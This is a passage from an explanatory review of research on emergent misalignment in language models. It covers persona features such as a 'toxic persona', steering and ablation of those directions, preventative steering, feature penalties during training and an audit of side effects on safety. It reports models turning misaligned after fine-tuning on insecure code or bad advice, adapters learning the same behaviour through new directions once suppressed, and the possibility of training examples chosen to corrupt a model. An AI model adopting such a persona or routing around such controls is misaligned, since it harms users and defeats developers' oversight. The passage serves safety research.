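Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this behaviour in GPT-4o. As OpenAI researchers, they could record the model's activations, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on those from its middle layer. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

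They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. A rise doesn't prove that a feature causes anything, so they added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They adjusted the strength of each addition so that at most 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

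Subtracting the same directions reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, again keeping incoherent answers within the 10 per cent limit. The researchers chose and tested the features on the same 44 prompts, so the effect may be somewhat weaker on other prompts.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas adding a feature for satire did cause factual errors. Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features, so a developer who suppresses only one may leave part of the problem in place.

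Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during its first training run. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give such answers, because this makes the answers more probable. As a result, the model also shows that character's other habits.

These features could also warn a developer early. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already clearly more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment itself appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad in the case of health advice, and 75 per cent in the case of code. For the support company, 5 per cent would be 150 answers and 25 per cent would be 750. (A smaller share can still do harm, especially if someone has chosen the examples to corrupt the model.)

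Ordinary retraining may be simpler than feature suppression. Wang and colleagues took a model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead brought the figure down to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Retraining on another subject therefore seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without fully reversing the original lesson.

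### Undoing misalignment in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with downloadable weights. They trained rank-32 adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. They compared each model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, which cancelled out feature changes caused only by the subject.

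Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. In Gemma 2 9B, turning down one feature connected with megalomaniacal speech reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent for all three subjects of advice. Turning up a weakened feature worked about as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role lowered misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

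These are the best results among the many features and strengths tried. Each rate comes from only about 240 answers, so 1.7 per cent is four answers. Steering with some features that strongly caused misalignment in an original model did not repair the fine-tuned models. Steering also did not make the answers more coherent.

Other attempts at repair have been less successful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty, with a direction measured before the fine-tuning, reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method. The direction still worked as intended, because the model's score on a separate honesty test rose well above its original level. A good part of the misalignment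 was therefore evidently unrelated to honesty.

### Do the directions exist before fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model can already represent, researchers should be able to find the directions for that character before any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. The model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in its activations had to come from the description.

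Nadaf did this for four subjects and kept the four strongest directions of difference for each. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for randomly chosen sets. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. The directions therefore existed before the bad training and were enough to cause the behaviour.

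Nadaf started from a chat model, so post-training could have created the directions. However, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that a similar direction already helps distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base version of Qwen2.5 32B. The direction scored about 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features back to the text that models learn from. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these four models were trained on, so the researchers used a million web pages from an open collection instead. They ran the pages through the models and ranked each page by how strongly it activated a harmful feature. The highest-ranked pages included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, sarcastic opinion pieces, and texts about getting around rules.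 The ranking shows what kind of text the features respond to, but not which pages created them.

Training on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. The researchers had a language model turn the pages into answers to invented questions, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was also incoherent 32 per cent of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, misalignment reached 10.4 per cent with little incoherence. New questions and answers based on random pages produced only 4.0 per cent in the same model. So both the themes and the form of the text matter, but it isn't clear whether the form matters because of the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing.

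### Removing a direction while the adapter trains

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The method ablates an unwanted direction v at chosen layers throughout training. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

The ablation also affects the gradient. If g is the gradient that arrives from the later layers, the part that passes back through the ablation is

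g − (v·g)v

which has no component along v. The earlier layers therefore get no signal, through that point, to produce more or less of v. If the adapter can learn its task some other way, it has to do so.

Casademunt and colleagues took their directions from an autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, suppressing the directions from principal component analysis reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. According to Nadaf, a developer using the method has to train a misaligned model first to get the directions.

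Drake and Eberstadt tried the same intervention with a single direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code. Across three runs, 0.8 to 2.0 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 to 10.0 per cent when they ablated a random direction. The adapter still learned most of its narrow task. In one run, 8.0 per cent of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4 per cent with the random direction.

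Nadaf's version ablated the shared directions throughout training on bad advice, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Ablating random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for that fell from 0.902 to zero.

Losing the bad advice is not a problem in itself, but the result makes it hard to tell whether the ablation blocked misalignment in particular or much of what the adapter was learning. Both scores come from the same judgements of how aligned an answer is, so a model that gives good answers everywhere must fail at giving bad ones. A model trained on harmless data under the same ablation did learn its task, but Nadaf points out that this score has the same flaw. The experiment did not test general ability.

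When Nadaf ablated the directions only after training the adapter, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. Prevention was much more effective in this model. The adapter may have learned additional ways to produce the behaviour.

The place of the intervention mattered too. Nadaf also removed the same directions from the updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream. This had no effect, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned against 26.7. A matrix that can't learn to write more of a direction may still write more of it if its inputs from an earlier layer change. That would explain the result, but Nadaf did not test it.

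### Adding the unwanted direction instead

Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed what looks like the opposite approach in 2025. Their persona vectors are directions for traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). A developer only has to describe the trait in words. As Lambert explains, a language model then writes pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers questions under each instruction, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases, as with the French and English replies.

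A developer can suppress the trait in a finished model by subtracting the vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The support company would add the flattery vector to the model's activations while the adapter trained on the flattering answers, then run the adapter without it.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Let s be the amount of flattery that the adapter's weights produce, starting at zero, and c the amount that the developer adds. Suppose the training answers fit best when the later layers receive 4 units, so that training minimises

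(s + c − 4)²

Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce 4 units. If the developer adds 4 units by steering during training, the error is already zero, so the weights don't change. The table gives the result for each intervention.

| During training | Flattery that later layers receive in training | Flattery left in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 4 |
| Add 3 | 4 | 1 |
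| Add 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector during fine-tuning supplies the flattery needed to fit the training data. Ablation stops any flattery the weights produce from affecting later layers, so producing more no longer improves the fit. Both methods remove the training pressure to change the weights along that direction. Subtracting the vector increases that pressure, because the weights must also produce enough flattery to offset what was subtracted.

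Drake and Eberstadt observed this last effect in real models. When they subtracted a misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent in the 7B model and from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent in the 32B model. Subtracting random directions did not raise the rate in any of the three runs at either size. Subtraction is the usual way to suppress a trait in a finished model, but using it during training could make the problem worse.

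They conclude that removing a direction during training works when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is open, as in bad medical advice. Nadaf's experiment is a reason for caution about the second claim, because ablation prevented misalignment even though the adapter was learning openly bad advice. Whether the direction is subtracted or ablated may therefore matter more than which dataset is used, although the two studies also used different models and one of them trained every weight.

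Persona vectors can also help a developer check the training data. According to Lambert, a developer can identify the examples likely to shift a trait by comparing each example's activations along the vector with the model's usual ones. If the support company can find the flattering answers this way, it can rewrite them before training and may not need steering.

### Penalising features during training

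A third way to prevent misalignment is to make certain features expensive. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. While they trained an adapter, they compared each feature's strength z with its strength z₀ in the original model on the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, they added

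λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

to the training loss. If a feature has a strength of 1 in the original model and 3 in the adapted one, the penalty is 4λ. If it falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models were only about 4 per cent worse at giving bad advice on the subject they were trained on. They therefore learned the narrow task with little wider misalignment, which Nadaf's ablation had not achieved. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested on prompts they had not used to choose the features.

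The protection wore off when training went on for more than one pass over the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could cause misalignment, and penalising those as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. The adapter had apparently learned to produce the same behaviour through other directions. The support company plans a single pass, so this would be less of a problem for it than for a company that trains for longer.

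In their comparison, the penalty gave a better balance between safety and the narrow task than preventative steering, suppression after training, or inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out afterwards. Like the vector in preventative steering, the instruction accounts for the behaviour during training, so the weights change less to produce it. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, such an instruction cut misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero. A developer should probably try inoculation prompting first, because it takes almost no extra effort.

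### An audit of preventative steering

Preventative steering became attractive partly because it preserves a model's general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserves safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). During training, they added the matching persona vector at one layer, with strengths from 0 to 3.

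The original models scored between 4 and 34 per cent for the trait, and fine-tuning without steering raised the scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. The next table shows the trait score at the strongest setting, and the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded without and with steering.

| Model and trait | Trait score, steered | Harmful requests, not steered | Harmful requests, steered |
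|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Preventative steering prevented only part of the change. It worked best for sycophancy in Llama and hardly at all for hallucination in the same model. Coherence had not declined even at the strongest setting tested, so stronger steering might have prevented more of the change.

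Safety mostly improved, and for hallucination it improved far more than the trait did. The hallucination data seem to have badly weakened refusals, and the steering may have counteracted that. But Tang and colleagues did not test random vectors. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs, random directions applied during training also tended to lower misalignment, so some of the safety improvement could come from any disturbance to training.

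Tang and colleagues single out sycophancy in Llama as the exception, because harmful requests succeeded more often after steering. The larger Qwen model's result on XSTest, a different set of unsafe requests, looks at least as serious. Its compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent with sycophancy steering, while its HarmBench score did not change. Accuracy on MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these changes.

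Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences such as 8.2 against 11.9 per cent may be due to chance. The audit also doesn't show whether prevention works better than suppression afterwards. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors while the original models ran, and trait scores fell below 6 per cent, but those models had never learned the traits from the bad data. A fair comparison would require subtracting the vectors from the fine-tuned models, whose scores were 89 per cent or more before any suppression.
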